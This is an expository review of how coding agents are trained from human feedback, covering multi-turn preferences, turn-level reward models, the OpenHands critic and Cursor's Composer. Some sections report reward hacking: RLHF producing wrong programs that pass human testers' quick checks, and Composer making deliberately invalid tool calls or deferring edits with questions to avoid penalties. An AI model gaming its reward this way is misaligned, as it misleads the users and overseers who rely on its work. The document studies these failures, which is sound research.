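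Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that collecting preferences over single turns is why language models so often guess what a user means instead of asking. They argue that annotators who see only one turn find it hard to judge how useful a question is, and may prefer a complete answer that assumes too much.

At turn 1, annotators can still tell whether a reply is clear, whether it addresses the reported symptom, and whether the user could answer any question it asks. An experienced programmer can also see that nothing in the report points to rounding yet. But nobody can know yet whether rounding is the cause, what the log will print, or whether this particular policy would understand the output. A log line is worth little to a policy that can't use it, and annotators may imagine how they themselves would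 continue rather than how the policy would.

### Wrong programs that pass a quick check

People also misjudge things they could check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can make wrong programs harder for people to catch. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder 7B on correct solutions to problems from APPS, a collection of programming tasks, then trained it with PPO.

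The researchers did not have enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, their evaluators had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. This reward correlated with the evaluators' judgements at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

Ten students then judged programs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Training raised the share of programs they approved by 14.3 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the students accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs before training and 47.9% after it. They spent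 slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the extra errors did not come from carelessness. The later programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass all of the three to five tests a student wrote.

No human judged programs during training, so the experiment is less direct than its title suggests. The policy learned to pass two weak tests, and people who wrote similar tests missed the same faults.

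Chandna, Fluri and Carroll also found flaws in the set-up, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut off about a third of the programming problems, so the policy could not read them in full. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. In a separate question-answering experiment from the same paper, they restored the missing text, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. They did not rerun the programming experiment or the human study, so the size of the effect in programming remains uncertain.

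When Wen and colleagues rewarded a policy for actual correctness instead, it became more correct and misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the cut-off text was not the whole cause.

It seems safe to conclude only that a debugging policy rewarded for passing quick checks gets better at passing them. In the invented session, a user who retried a single request after the rounding edit might see the right total and approve the wrong fix.

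Approval may also become easier to earn over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes by AI agents and found that they approved a larger share as they gained experience. The agents may have improved in the meantime, but a reward model trained on such approvals would attribute any loosening of the reviewers' standards to better code.

### Waiting for the result

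Zhang, Knox and Choi propose a remedy, *double-turn* preferences, in which the annotator answers the assistant's question and reads its next reply before comparing the two options. If a question and a direct answer lead to equally good results, the direct answer is labelled as better, which discourages needless questions.

They tested this on factual questions with several possible meanings, using simulated users. It raised F1 by 4 to 5 points for three base models compared with training on standard preferences. F1 combines the share of expected answers a model gives with the share of its answers that are right.

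One more turn would not always be enough in debugging. In the invented session, the assistant misplaces the copy in the turn after the log line and breaks a working test. If it had tried a second rounding edit instead, 6 tests would probably still have passed. Someone comparing the two branches by test counts at that point would prefer the rounding edit, but someone who read the log output would see which branch had made progress.

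*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) describes the same problem with language models as judges. In one household task, an agent had to heat a mug before putting it in its place. When the judge saw only the immediate result of each action, it scored putting the mug down at 0.90, but walking to the microwave at only 0.22 and opening it at 0.18. When it could read the rest of the session, it identified the microwave steps as necessary. Across 2,849 actions, seeing the immediate result changed an action's position in the judge's ranking by about two places on average.

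The effect of hindsight is easy to misjudge when comparing judges that see different amounts of a session. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) notes that a judge can't select a step it hasn't been shown, so the judges may disagree even if hindsight has no effect. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* avoids this problem by having the judge score every action separately.

People's ratings of a conversation can change a great deal once they learn its outcome. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 200 people to take shopping advice from chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot once after deciding whether to buy and again after learning whether the product met their requirements. The average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65 out of 5 for a chatbot trained on preferences given before the outcome, but barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71, for one trained on preferences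 given after a simulated outcome. Buyers regretted 64% of their decisions with the first chatbot and 23% with the second.

In that study, a language model supplied the training preferences, and the task was shopping rather than debugging. But hindsight should be easier to provide for code, because a trainer can often run the program and show the annotator the real result instead of simulating one.

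### Comparing whole conversations

People can also compare two finished sessions. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) collected 6,858 votes from users who had asked two anonymous agents for the same website and tried both results for one to ten minutes. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), 30 participants watched videos of two agents trying to undo a harmful action. Before choosing, they had to write down what each agent had completed, as opposed to what it had attempted. This rule would also be useful for judging debugging, since a confident summary can hide a failed fix.

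A vote for one whole session does not identify the turns that made it better. Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, solve this with a critic. They first train a *preference model* to estimate the probability that a judge would prefer one finished conversation to another. If we leave out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the value of reply $y$ after conversation $x$ is

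$$Q(x, y) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{finished conversation} \succ \text{a rival conversation}) \mid x, y\big],$$

where the rival comes from the current policy on the same task. The critic predicts this probability before each turn, much as in RLEF, with the chance of winning a comparison in place of the test result. In the invented session, the log line could earn credit if sessions that reach the log output usually go on to win.

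Shani and colleagues trained small models to act as a teacher in conversations with a simulated student. They compared three ways of judging:

- **Single reply, judged at once.** The judge sees two possible replies and chooses by their likely effect on the whole conversation.
- **Single reply, judged after the ending.** The researchers continue the conversation from each reply, and the judge compares the two finished conversations.
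- **Whole conversation.** The judge compares two complete conversations that may differ from the first turn.

With ordinary reward-model training, the policy trained on whole conversations won about 60% of comparisons against each of the policies trained on single replies. With a 3-billion-parameter model and a stronger judge, it won 82% against the policy trained on replies judged at once. The method with the preference model won more than 90%.

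Seeing how the conversation ended did not improve judgements of single replies. The policy trained on replies judged at once won 51.5% of comparisons against the policy trained on replies judged after the ending. Shani and colleagues suggest that the continuations become misleading as training changes the policy, because they show how an older version would have finished. They also point out that single-reply judgements compare only replies to the same preceding conversation. Such judgements could establish that the log line is better than another rounding edit at turn 2, but not that a session opening with the log line is better than one opening with a guess.

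These results come from a favorable setting. A language model supplied all the preferences, and its instructions described good teaching, which is partly a matter of style, whereas fixing a bug depends on a few decisive turns. Still, the method also worked in a second task with a numerical goal, selling a car for a high price. It learned from comparisons alone and did as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on the price itself, with average scores of 58.6 and 58.4. Comparisons of whole sessions can therefore provide enough information to train on, at least when the judge is consistent.

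### SWEET-RL: scoring turns with the answer in hand

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also starts with pairs of whole sessions, but uses them to train a reward model that scores each turn. The reward model has access to a reference solution that the policy doesn't. The better session in each pair is chosen by final reward rather than by a person, although the method would work just as well with human choices.

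The researchers built a benchmark called ColBench. In its programming task, the policy must write a Python function of up to 50 lines, given the function's signature and a description that leaves out many details, such as what to do in unusual cases. The policy can ask a simulated user questions about these details. Llama 3.1 70B plays the user, with access to the reference code, and answers briefly in plain language without writing code. The policy submits its function after at most ten rounds, and the reward is 1 if the function passes all ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise.

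Training has two stages. In the first, the reward model reads a better session (+) and a worse session (−) on the same task. It gives every turn a score $A_\theta(o_t, a_t, c)$, where $o_t$ is the conversation so far, $a_t$ is the reply and $c$ is the reference solution. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_t A_\theta(o_t^+, a_t^+, c) - \beta \sum_t A_\theta(o_t^-, a_t^-, c)\Big),$$

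which is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to each session's total, with β setting the scale. The score itself comes from comparing two language models:

$$A_\theta(o_t, a_t, c) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid o_t, a_t^{1:l-1}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid o_t, a_t^{1:l-1}, c)}.$$

Here $a_t^l$ is the $l$-th of the reply's $L$ tokens, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, and $\pi_\theta$ is a copy that training adjusts. A reply scores well if the adjusted copy assigns it a higher per-token probability than the original does.

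Suppose the four turns of the successful debugging session score −0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9, for a total of 1.6, and a failed session on the same bug totals −0.8. With β = 1, the formula gives a 92% probability that the first session is better. It would give the same probability if the log line scored 0 and the fix 1.5. A single pair of sessions therefore can't determine how to divide credit between turns.

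The reward model has to learn how to divide credit among the turns by comparing many pairs of sessions. If both sessions in a pair open with the same guess about rounding, that guess's score appears in both totals and cancels out, so the model learns only from the turns where the sessions differ. If replies that ask about a missing detail appear more often in better sessions, their scores rise. Access to the reference solution helps the reward model identify which missing details matter.

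In the second stage, the policy writes 16 possible replies at each turn of the recorded sessions, and the reward model ranks them. The researchers pick one reply at random from the top half and one from the bottom half, then use DPO to train the policy to favour the first. The policy reads only the conversation. This stage needs no further contact with users, which would be a large saving if the users were real.

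### Results on ColBench

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 new programming tasks, with GPT-4o for comparison. In every row except the first, the models get up to ten rounds with the simulated user.

| Model and training | Hidden tests passed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answering at once | 11.8% | 6.9% |
| Untrained | 34.2% | 22.4% |
| Imitating successful sessions | 40.9% | 28.2% |
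| DPO on whole sessions | 48.0% | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL | 56.8% | 40.4% |
| SWEET-RL without the reference solution | 44.0% | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL with a separate numerical output for the score | 45.3% | 36.2% |
| SWEET-RL without dividing by reply length | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 54.6% | 40.4% |

The untrained model's success rate more than tripled when it talked to the user. SWEET-RL then raised it to GPT-4o's level, six points above DPO on whole sessions. This form of DPO trains the policy to favour everything in a better session over everything in a worse one. SWEET-RL also beat it with the 70B model, 45.6% to 41.8%, even though the recorded sessions came from the weaker 8B model.

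Most of the benefit depended on the reference solution. Without it, scoring each turn produced a worse policy than whole-session DPO. If a turn-level reward model has no more information than the policy, its scores may be guesses about which turns mattered. But access to the solution was not enough by itself. When Zhou and colleagues gave an untrained language model the reference solution and had it choose between replies, results improved only slightly, because the length and format of the replies easily swayed its choices.

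The comparison with whole-session DPO is not quite even, since SWEET-RL has extra information and also trains on freshly written replies. With 3,000 training sessions, SWEET-RL did worse than whole-session DPO, and it did better only with more sessions.

Zhang's survey argues that a reward model's scores are only predictions of credit until someone checks them against what happens after the action. Zhou and colleagues ran such a check by having an untrained policy propose several replies at each turn, carrying out the one with the highest score and measuring how often the session succeeded. SWEET-RL's scores gave the best results of the methods they tried, including a critic that predicted the chance of success.

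### From missing requirements to unknown causes

The most useful idea for debugging is to give the reward model the official fix, which training tasks from real repositories usually include. With the fix for the wrong totals, a reward model would have the information to judge at turn 1 that rounding was irrelevant, and at turn 2 that logging the list was a good way to find the fault. The annotator in the first example lacked this information.

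The reward model may score a lucky guess too highly. If the policy copied the list at turn 1 without any evidence, the reply would match the reference and probably score very well. This matters less when bugs vary, because a guess then seldom matches the reference, and the policy should still learn to look for evidence first. If most training bugs have the same cause, however, it may learn to guess that cause. A reward model that is given only the official fix could also mark down a different but correct repair, as a rubric can.

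ColBench's programming task leaves out most of what makes debugging hard. The policy cannot run its code before submitting, so it never reads an error message or abandons a failed fix. The simulated user also knows the answer to every question, whereas real users often don't. *UserSWE* (2026) analysed 13,530 sessions in which a commercial coding assistant changed code, and in 53% of them the user began with a clear symptom and no idea of the cause. Such a user could say when the totals go wrong but not whether two requests share a list.

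SWEET-RL's results therefore provide evidence about asking for missing requirements, but little about persisting after a failed test or recovering from a wrong hypothesis. Testing those behaviors would require training the same kind of reward model on sessions that include execution feedback.

### Star ratings from developers

Developers who use coding agents in their own work can judge a session by whether it helped them, but most datasets of their preferences cover pieces of work smaller than a session. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), for example, uses choices between code completions, edits and chat replies.

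Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of longer work in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, a study of more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Each time the agent stopped, the interface prompted the user to give one to five stars to that *work segment*, which is everything the agent did between the user's request and the stop. In a sample the researchers classified, most users were fixing bugs or creating programs from scratch.

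A work segment can contain many turns. If the agent carried out all four turns of the invented session without stopping, they would share one rating, which is uniform credit. If it stopped after each turn, the user could rate them separately, but might give the rounding edit four stars before noticing that the totals were still wrong. Chen and colleagues average the ratings within a session, which is reasonable for comparing agents but discards information about which segment went well.

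Users rated only about 5% of sessions, 1,747 in all, and gave an average of 4.07 stars. The rated sessions contained more user messages but were otherwise similar to the rest.

The ratings correlated only weakly with whether the code was pushed to a shared repository (0.117) or committed (0.101). Even the higher correlation accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in ratings. Still, low ratings reflected more than users' moods. When the researchers read 20 poorly rated sessions, they found repeated failures, such as failing tests and missing dependencies, and users who grew more frustrated as they spent many turns trying to recover. A low rating may therefore indicate that an agent persisted without making progress, but not at which turn it should have changed course.

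Users sometimes preferred the model that scored lower on benchmarks. GPT-5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude on four of the seven matching kinds of task. GPT-5 did better on both measures for ordinary repository issues, but for issues with missing details it scored 15.8% higher on the benchmark while users rated it 6.1% lower. Some of these comparisons had as few as 35 ratings, so they are only suggestive. Still, one might expect the two measures to disagree on issues with missing details, because the user has to supply those details and hidden tests do not measure how well the agent asks for them.

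Because ratings are rare, Chen and colleagues trained models to predict the missing ones from features of the session, including the user's tone and whether the agent pushed code. When comparing two versions of an agent, they used the real ratings to correct for errors in the predictions, which made their confidence intervals about 40% narrower. Training an agent on the predictions would be riskier, because the best predictor's correlation with the real ratings was only 0.29, and language models that read the full sessions reached between 0.14 and 0.23. Predictions this weak may be enough to compare two agents over thousands of sessions, but as a reward for a single session they would be mostly noise.

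## Learning from what developers kept: the OpenHands critic

Few users of the coding agent OpenHands leave star ratings, but they all decide whether to keep the code it wrote. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these decisions to train a reward model, which they call a *critic*. It scores pieces of an agent's work, unlike the critic in PPO, which is used only to compute advantages during training.

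The OpenHands team had already trained a critic on benchmark tasks. *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* describes how they passed each session's final result back through its steps with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. The turns of a successful four-turn session then get almost equal credit: 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 1. But developers rarely have hidden tests for the requests they type into a coding agent, so a critic for everyday use needs other evidence of success.

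### Tracing pull requests back to segments

Wang and colleagues split each conversation into *segments*, like the work segments that OpenHands users rated. Each segment runs from a user's message until the agent declares that it has finished. A benchmark task is normally a single segment because nobody replies to the agent. The study's 38,241 real conversations contained 151,837 segments, about four each, with an average length of 38,000 tokens.

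The evidence of success comes from *pull requests*. A pull request is a proposal to add a set of *commits*, or saved edits, to a shared repository, and the project's maintainers either merge it or reject it. To match segments to commits, the researchers searched the output of the agent's commands for the identifier that git, the version control program, prints when it creates a commit. They then looked for that identifier in the pull request. If the evidence was ambiguous, they left the segment unlabeled.

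This tracing supports two kinds of label. The *merge label* is 1 if the maintainers merged the pull request and 0 otherwise, and all the segments linked to that pull request share it. *Code survival* is the fraction of a segment's own lines that remain in the final change:

$$\text{survival}(s_i) = \frac{\sum_{c \in C_i} \text{lines of } c \text{ in the final change}}{\sum_{c \in C_i} \text{lines of } c},$$

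where $C_i$ is the set of commits traced to segment $s_i$, and the count covers added and modified lines. Both labels are rare. Only 9,750 segments (6%) have a merge label, and 5,349 (4%) have a survival score.

Merge labels assign uniform credit on a larger scale. When a pull request is merged, every linked segment gets a 1, even though several conversations can feed into the same pull request and a developer may rewrite the agent's code before merging it. Merging also depends on the kind of work. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that maintainers merged 84% of agents' documentation changes but only 64% of their fixes and 55% of their performance improvements. A critic could therefore predict merges better than chance just by recognising documentation changes.

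### Scoring the four-turn session

Suppose the user replies after every turn of the invented session and the assistant commits its edit each time, so that each turn is its own segment. The table uses invented line counts and assumes the maintainers merge the pull request.

| Turn | Lines committed | Lines in the final change | Survival | Merge label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: wrong guess about rounding | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
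| 2: log line | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3: copy in the wrong place | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 4: fix | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The log line revealed the bug, but its survival score is zero, the same as the wrong guess. Developers normally remove temporary log lines before merging, so even the most useful ones score zero. Collecting more sessions corrects the errors in uniform credit, but it would not correct this one, because the same error occurs every time someone cleans up properly.

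The misplaced copy gets 0.2 because one of its lines survived, and that line could even be the copy itself. Wang and colleagues match lines by file and text, not by position, so a line moved to the right place in the same file still counts as kept.

The scores also depend on when the user speaks and when the assistant commits. If the user had made one request and the assistant had finished only after all four turns, the four commits would belong to one segment, with 7 of 17 lines kept and a score of 0.41. The best critic in the experiments was trained to count a segment as successful only if every line survived, so it would have treated this session as a failure even though the bug was fixed. If the assistant had cleaned up first and made a single commit at the end, the segment would score 1 despite the wrong guess. If turn 2 were a separate segment but the assistant never committed the log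 line, that turn would have no survival score.

### Kept code is not always good code

Survival misses much of what developers reject, because it is measured only after the agent has committed something. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) followed code from nearly 18,000 sessions in *SWE-chat*, in which developers used various agents. Only 59.4% of the lines the agents wrote reached a commit, and developers deleted 29.8% before committing.

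Developers may also keep code because they didn't check it. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, 65.0% of the agent's lines reached a commit, compared with 55.9% where people and agents shared the writing. But the code from those agent-written sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote. Baumann and colleagues can't tell whether the higher share reflects better-targeted code or less scrutiny. If it reflects less scrutiny, a critic trained on survival will learn to favour the kind of code that people check least.

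Following lines through later edits is also difficult. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, studied how long code lasts after merging. Depending on how they tracked and counted lines, code by the agent Devin could appear either to outlast human code or to be changed sooner. Few of these differences remained significant once they accounted for lines from the same repository changing together. Wang and colleagues stop counting at the merge, so they avoid having to track lines after it, but they also miss bugs that appear later.

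### Twenty-four features for the unlabeled segments

A critic trained on survival alone could learn from only 4% of the segments. To use the rest, Wang and colleagues also trained it to predict 24 *rubric features*, most of which describe possible problems. Thirteen concern the agent's behavior, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests, failing to investigate an error, or repeating the same failed action at least three times. Nine concern the user's next message, including its tone and whether it corrects the agent or asks it to undo work. The other two record infrastructure faults and whether the agent caused them. Unlike SWE-TRACE's rubrics, which a language model writes for each bug, these features are the same for every task.

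OpenAI's o3 model labeled all the segments using the agent's actions and the user's reply, if there was one, but it was not given data on whether the code survived. The critic is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that predicts the rubric features and the chance of success together. On a segment with no survival score, training corrects only the rubric predictions. This still helps because the critic gets better at detecting loops or missing tests, and its prediction of success relies on the same internal representation. The critic takes about one second per segment, whereas o3 takes 17.

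The rubric can distinguish turns that survival scores can't. o3 might mark the rounding edit as insufficient analysis and the user's complaint that the totals are still wrong as a correction, but find no fault with the log line. However, all the behavioral features are faults, so they don't distinguish a turn that discovers the cause of a bug from one that merely does nothing wrong. The log line's survival score, if it has one, is still zero.

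The accuracy of o3's labels is also unclear. The critic reproduced them with an average AUC of 0.78, but Wang and colleagues point out that this measures agreement with o3, not with people.

The features predicted test results much better than they predicted what developers kept. On SWE-bench, agents that repeated a failed action succeeded 20 percentage points less often than others, and agents that failed to debug properly succeeded 18 points less often. In real use, poor debugging made no significant difference, and agents that looped succeeded 6 points more often. Looping seems unlikely to help, but agents may loop more in projects where developers accept most changes. Even so, a critic trained on these outcomes is unlikely to learn to penalize repetition. The clearest warning sign in real use was a request to remove or revert the work, which lowered success by 13 points.

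### How well the critics predict and select

Wang and colleagues tested their critics on held-out segments from real use and on SWE-bench Verified. On the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted every task four times, and the critic picked one of the eight attempts. The table covers the 148 tasks that had both successful and failed attempts, the only ones where the choice matters. The last two columns show early stopping, in which the agent keeps making attempts until the critic scores one above 0.5.

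| Critic's training | AUC on real outcomes | Best of 8 | Early stopping: gain over random | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% | – | 8 |
| Benchmark tasks only | 0.45–0.48 | 45.6% | +12.9 | 5.12 |
| Merge labels | 0.64 | 57.1% | +13.7 | 4.13 |
| Merge labels and rubrics | 0.58 | 72.1% | +18.4 | 1.44 |
| Survival | 0.65 | 63.6% | +19.1 | 1.76 |
| Survival and rubrics: all lines kept | 0.69 | 73.8% | +17.7 | 1.35 |
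| Survival and rubrics: at least half kept | 0.54 | 72.1% | +18.4 | 1.48 |
| Survival and rubrics: exact fraction | 0.51 | 45.6% | +12.8 | 4.80 |

The critic trained only on benchmark tasks was near chance at predicting real outcomes. Its F1 score of 0.85 on merges was misleadingly high because the critic predicted success almost every time and about three quarters of the segments belonged to merged pull requests. It also did worse than random selection on SWE-bench.

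OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) presents survival as a stronger training signal than merge labels. Its best critic, which combined survival with rubrics, reached an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for merge labels with rubrics. But each critic was tested on its own kind of label, and a label that many segments share is harder to predict from any one of them. Rubrics did not reliably improve prediction. They lowered the AUC for merge labels from 0.64 to 0.58, and two of the three versions that combined them with survival did worse than survival alone.

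As with SWE-RM, recognising easy requests can raise a critic's AUC without helping it compare attempts at the same task. In an extreme example from Srinivasan and colleagues, a predictor that used only how often agents had solved each issue reached an AUC of 0.97 across all runs, but exactly 0.50 when comparing runs on the same issue.

The selection results are a better test of this. The improvement from 57.9% to 73.8% amounts to 4.7 points over all 500 benchmark tasks, because no critic can change the outcome of 352 of them. This gain may come mainly from recognising which Claude model made each attempt. When the best critic chose among four attempts by a single model, it beat random choice by only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. The critic that predicted the exact fraction of surviving lines was also slightly better than random on each model separately, but 12.3 points worse than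 random when the attempts were mixed, probably because it favoured the weaker model. If it always chose the weaker model, always choosing the stronger one would have solved about 70% of the other 148 tasks without any critic.

Rubrics seem to make the critic less dependent on one model's behavior. The critic trained on survival alone beat random choice by 7.0 points for Sonnet but did 8.1 points worse than random for Opus.

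The early stopping results are even harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues report a gain of 17.7 points with 83% fewer attempts, but the three critics that picked worse than random also gained 12.8 to 13.7 points. Part of the gain seems to come from how the comparison was set up. A low number of attempts doesn't by itself show that a critic is good, since a critic that accepted everything would need only one.

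### Choosing examples for fine-tuning

The researchers also used the critic to choose training data for Qwen3-Coder-30B. Each training set contained 3,673 real segments. Before this training, the model solved 233 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (46.6%). It solved 231 after training on random segments and 239 after training on the critic's choices, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It did better after training on segments whose code had survived in full, solving 252 (50.4%).

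So developers' actual decisions were more useful than the critic's predictions, at least where those decisions were available. But in the invented session, only turn 4 would qualify for the training set, so the model would train on the final fix but not on the log line that made it possible.

### Abandoning an attempt or repairing it

Wang and colleagues tested early stopping as a way of choosing between finished attempts. If the critic rejects one, the agent starts again from scratch. This can raise the share of bugs that the system fixes, but the policy doesn't learn to repair a failed attempt, because its parameters never change and it never continues the work. *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) reports that in the product, a low score can also end a run in progress or trigger a retry.

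Judging an unfinished attempt is also harder. When Srinivasan and colleagues compared runs on the same issue, their predictor's AUC was only 0.54 after 40,000 tokens and 0.56 after 60,000, by which point 77% of the runs had ended. A measure that used the official fix to check whether the agent had edited the right places reached only 0.62, even at the end of the run. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Its small monitor, trained on the outcomes of completed runs, gave a useful signal at its first check, where general-purpose models were near chance, and cost far less to run. Such a monitor can save money by recognising tasks the agent can't solve, even if it can't tell which attempt at a solvable task is going badly.

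Stopping a run early can lose a fix it would have found. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* measures this for runs that its monitor stopped but that would otherwise have succeeded. At the looser of two alarm settings, 27.5% of these runs failed after a restart from scratch, compared with 8.8% when the new attempt could reuse the old edits. *Termination Lag* (2026) studies the opposite problem, in which agents keep working after their patch is correct, and cites evidence that later edits can destroy a correct fix. A critic that recognised success early would help in those cases.

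The OpenHands critic has another mode, *iterative refinement*, that comes closer to teaching repair. OpenHands' *Critic (Experimental)* says it is off by default. If the predicted chance of success is below 60%, or the critic rates a specific fault such as insufficient testing as at least fairly likely, the agent receives a message with the score and the faults and must review its work. It can do this up to three times, with the whole conversation still available. The message names general faults, not the error in the code, so it may help little more than the bare notices of failure in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*. Wang and colleagues' experiments cover selection, early stopping and fine-tuning, but not this mode.

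More specific advice can work well. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read a session every 5 or 10 steps, point out errors such as a loop or an unsupported assumption, and suggest a direction without writing any commands. Its advice raised the success rates of six coding agents on SWE-bench Verified by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. The model learned from critiques by Claude Opus 4.6, not from what developers kept. Such advice may suit weaker agents best. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* tested an earlier method of this type, which raised a 9B model's success rate from 48.2% to 52.4% but lowered a 27B model's from 66.6% to 63.4%.

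To teach the policy itself to write code that survives, a trainer would have to reward survival. Wang and colleagues suggest using their critic for reinforcement learning, but rewarding each segment only for its own survival would discourage the log line as much as the wrong guess. Kevin's discounted sum would be an obvious remedy, since the tracing already shows which segments contributed to the same pull request. With γ = 0.4, the four turns of the invented session would receive 0.10, 0.24, 0.60 and 1. The log line would receive more than twice as much as the wrong guess, but still less than the misplaced copy.

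## Learning from user reactions and written hints: Cursor's Composer

The team behind the OpenHands critic suggested using it for reinforcement learning but did not try this. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, already trains its model Composer on how users respond to the model's work. Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and the tool was renamed Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor has published results from training Composer but few of the details needed to check them. Other researchers have tested similar methods more carefully, but mostly with simulated users and on tasks other than debugging.

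### A new version every five hours

Composer learns mainly in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Cursor therefore adds a stage of training on real conversations, in a repeating cycle:

1. The current version of Composer serves users, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from their conversations.
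2. Cursor turns the users' responses into rewards. Signs of success or failure include whether an edit stays in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up.
3. Training adjusts the model's parameters.
4. The new version goes through Cursor's benchmarks, and the company ships it if they show no significant decline.

The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because it means the conversations come from the same, or nearly the same, version of the model that Cursor is training. Jackson and colleagues add that the rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of conversations.

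Unlike a training task, a real request also normally gets only one attempt. GRPO then has no group of attempts to compare, so the trainer needs another estimate of the expected reward, such as the average across all requests. With that average, attempts at hard bugs mostly get negative advantages, even when the policy does as well as it can. Cursor does not say how it calculates advantages.

Cursor A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5. Edits persisted 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether these are relative changes or percentage points, or how long an edit had to persist to count, and they don't give a margin of error.

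The first two measures are also very close to the rewards. The test is therefore evidence that training changed what it was meant to change with real users, but not that Composer fixed more bugs. As with code survival, an edit may persist because nobody checked it. Faster responses might also have made users less dissatisfied, even if the code was no better.

### Two ways to avoid blame

Cursor's account of what went wrong is more useful for understanding credit assignment than its headline results. In the first failure, Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward.

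Suppose the policy has a 20% chance of fixing a hard bug, and the reward is +1 for a fix the user keeps and −1 for one the user rejects. A real attempt earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns no reward because the example is discarded.

Discarding broken calls from training can make the policy produce more of them. Negative rewards for real attempts make valid calls on hard tasks less probable. Since the probabilities must sum to one, other outputs become more probable, including broken calls, which receive no penalty because they were discarded.

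A debugging policy trained this way would learn to give up on the bugs that most require persistence. The average reward would also rise, since only the easier bugs would remain in the data. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. The same problem could arise with any rule that removes failures from the data, such as dropping every session in which the user left without replying.

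In the second failure, Composer began putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from its edits, so a turn that only asked a question could not lose reward for bad code. Jackson and colleagues say that because of a quirk in the reward function "the incentive never reverses", and that the rate of editing would have fallen sharply without a correction. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, but do not describe the new rule.

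The invented session shows why this is difficult. Suppose a kept edit earns +1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0. At turn 1, when the cause is unknown, an edit might have a 10% chance of success, which gives it an expected reward of −0.8. Asking a question scores better and is also good debugging. After the log output reveals the shared list, the next edit might have a 45% chance of success, for an expected reward of −0.1. Asking still scores slightly better, although the user has nothing useful to add. A policy trained on this rule would keep investigating after it had enough evidence to act.

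A fixed penalty for questions would discourage useful questions as well as useless ones. It would be better to credit each question with the change it makes to the next edit's expected reward. If a question raises that edit's chance of success from 10% to 60%, the expected reward rises from −0.8 to +0.2, so the question earns 1.0. A question that leaves the chance at 45% earns nothing. Sessions that end without an edit would also have to count as failures when the user wanted one, because otherwise the model could still avoid a penalty by asking questions endlessly.

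Preferences over single replies tend to produce the opposite fault, too few questions, because here too the rule gives a question no credit or blame for what happens after it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in real use, because users who want to get things done will notice it. Users probably would notice a model that stops editing. The argument is less convincing for subtle bugs, since the students in Wen and colleagues' experiment often approved wrong programs even after testing them.

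### Feedback on longer tasks

Composer now usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

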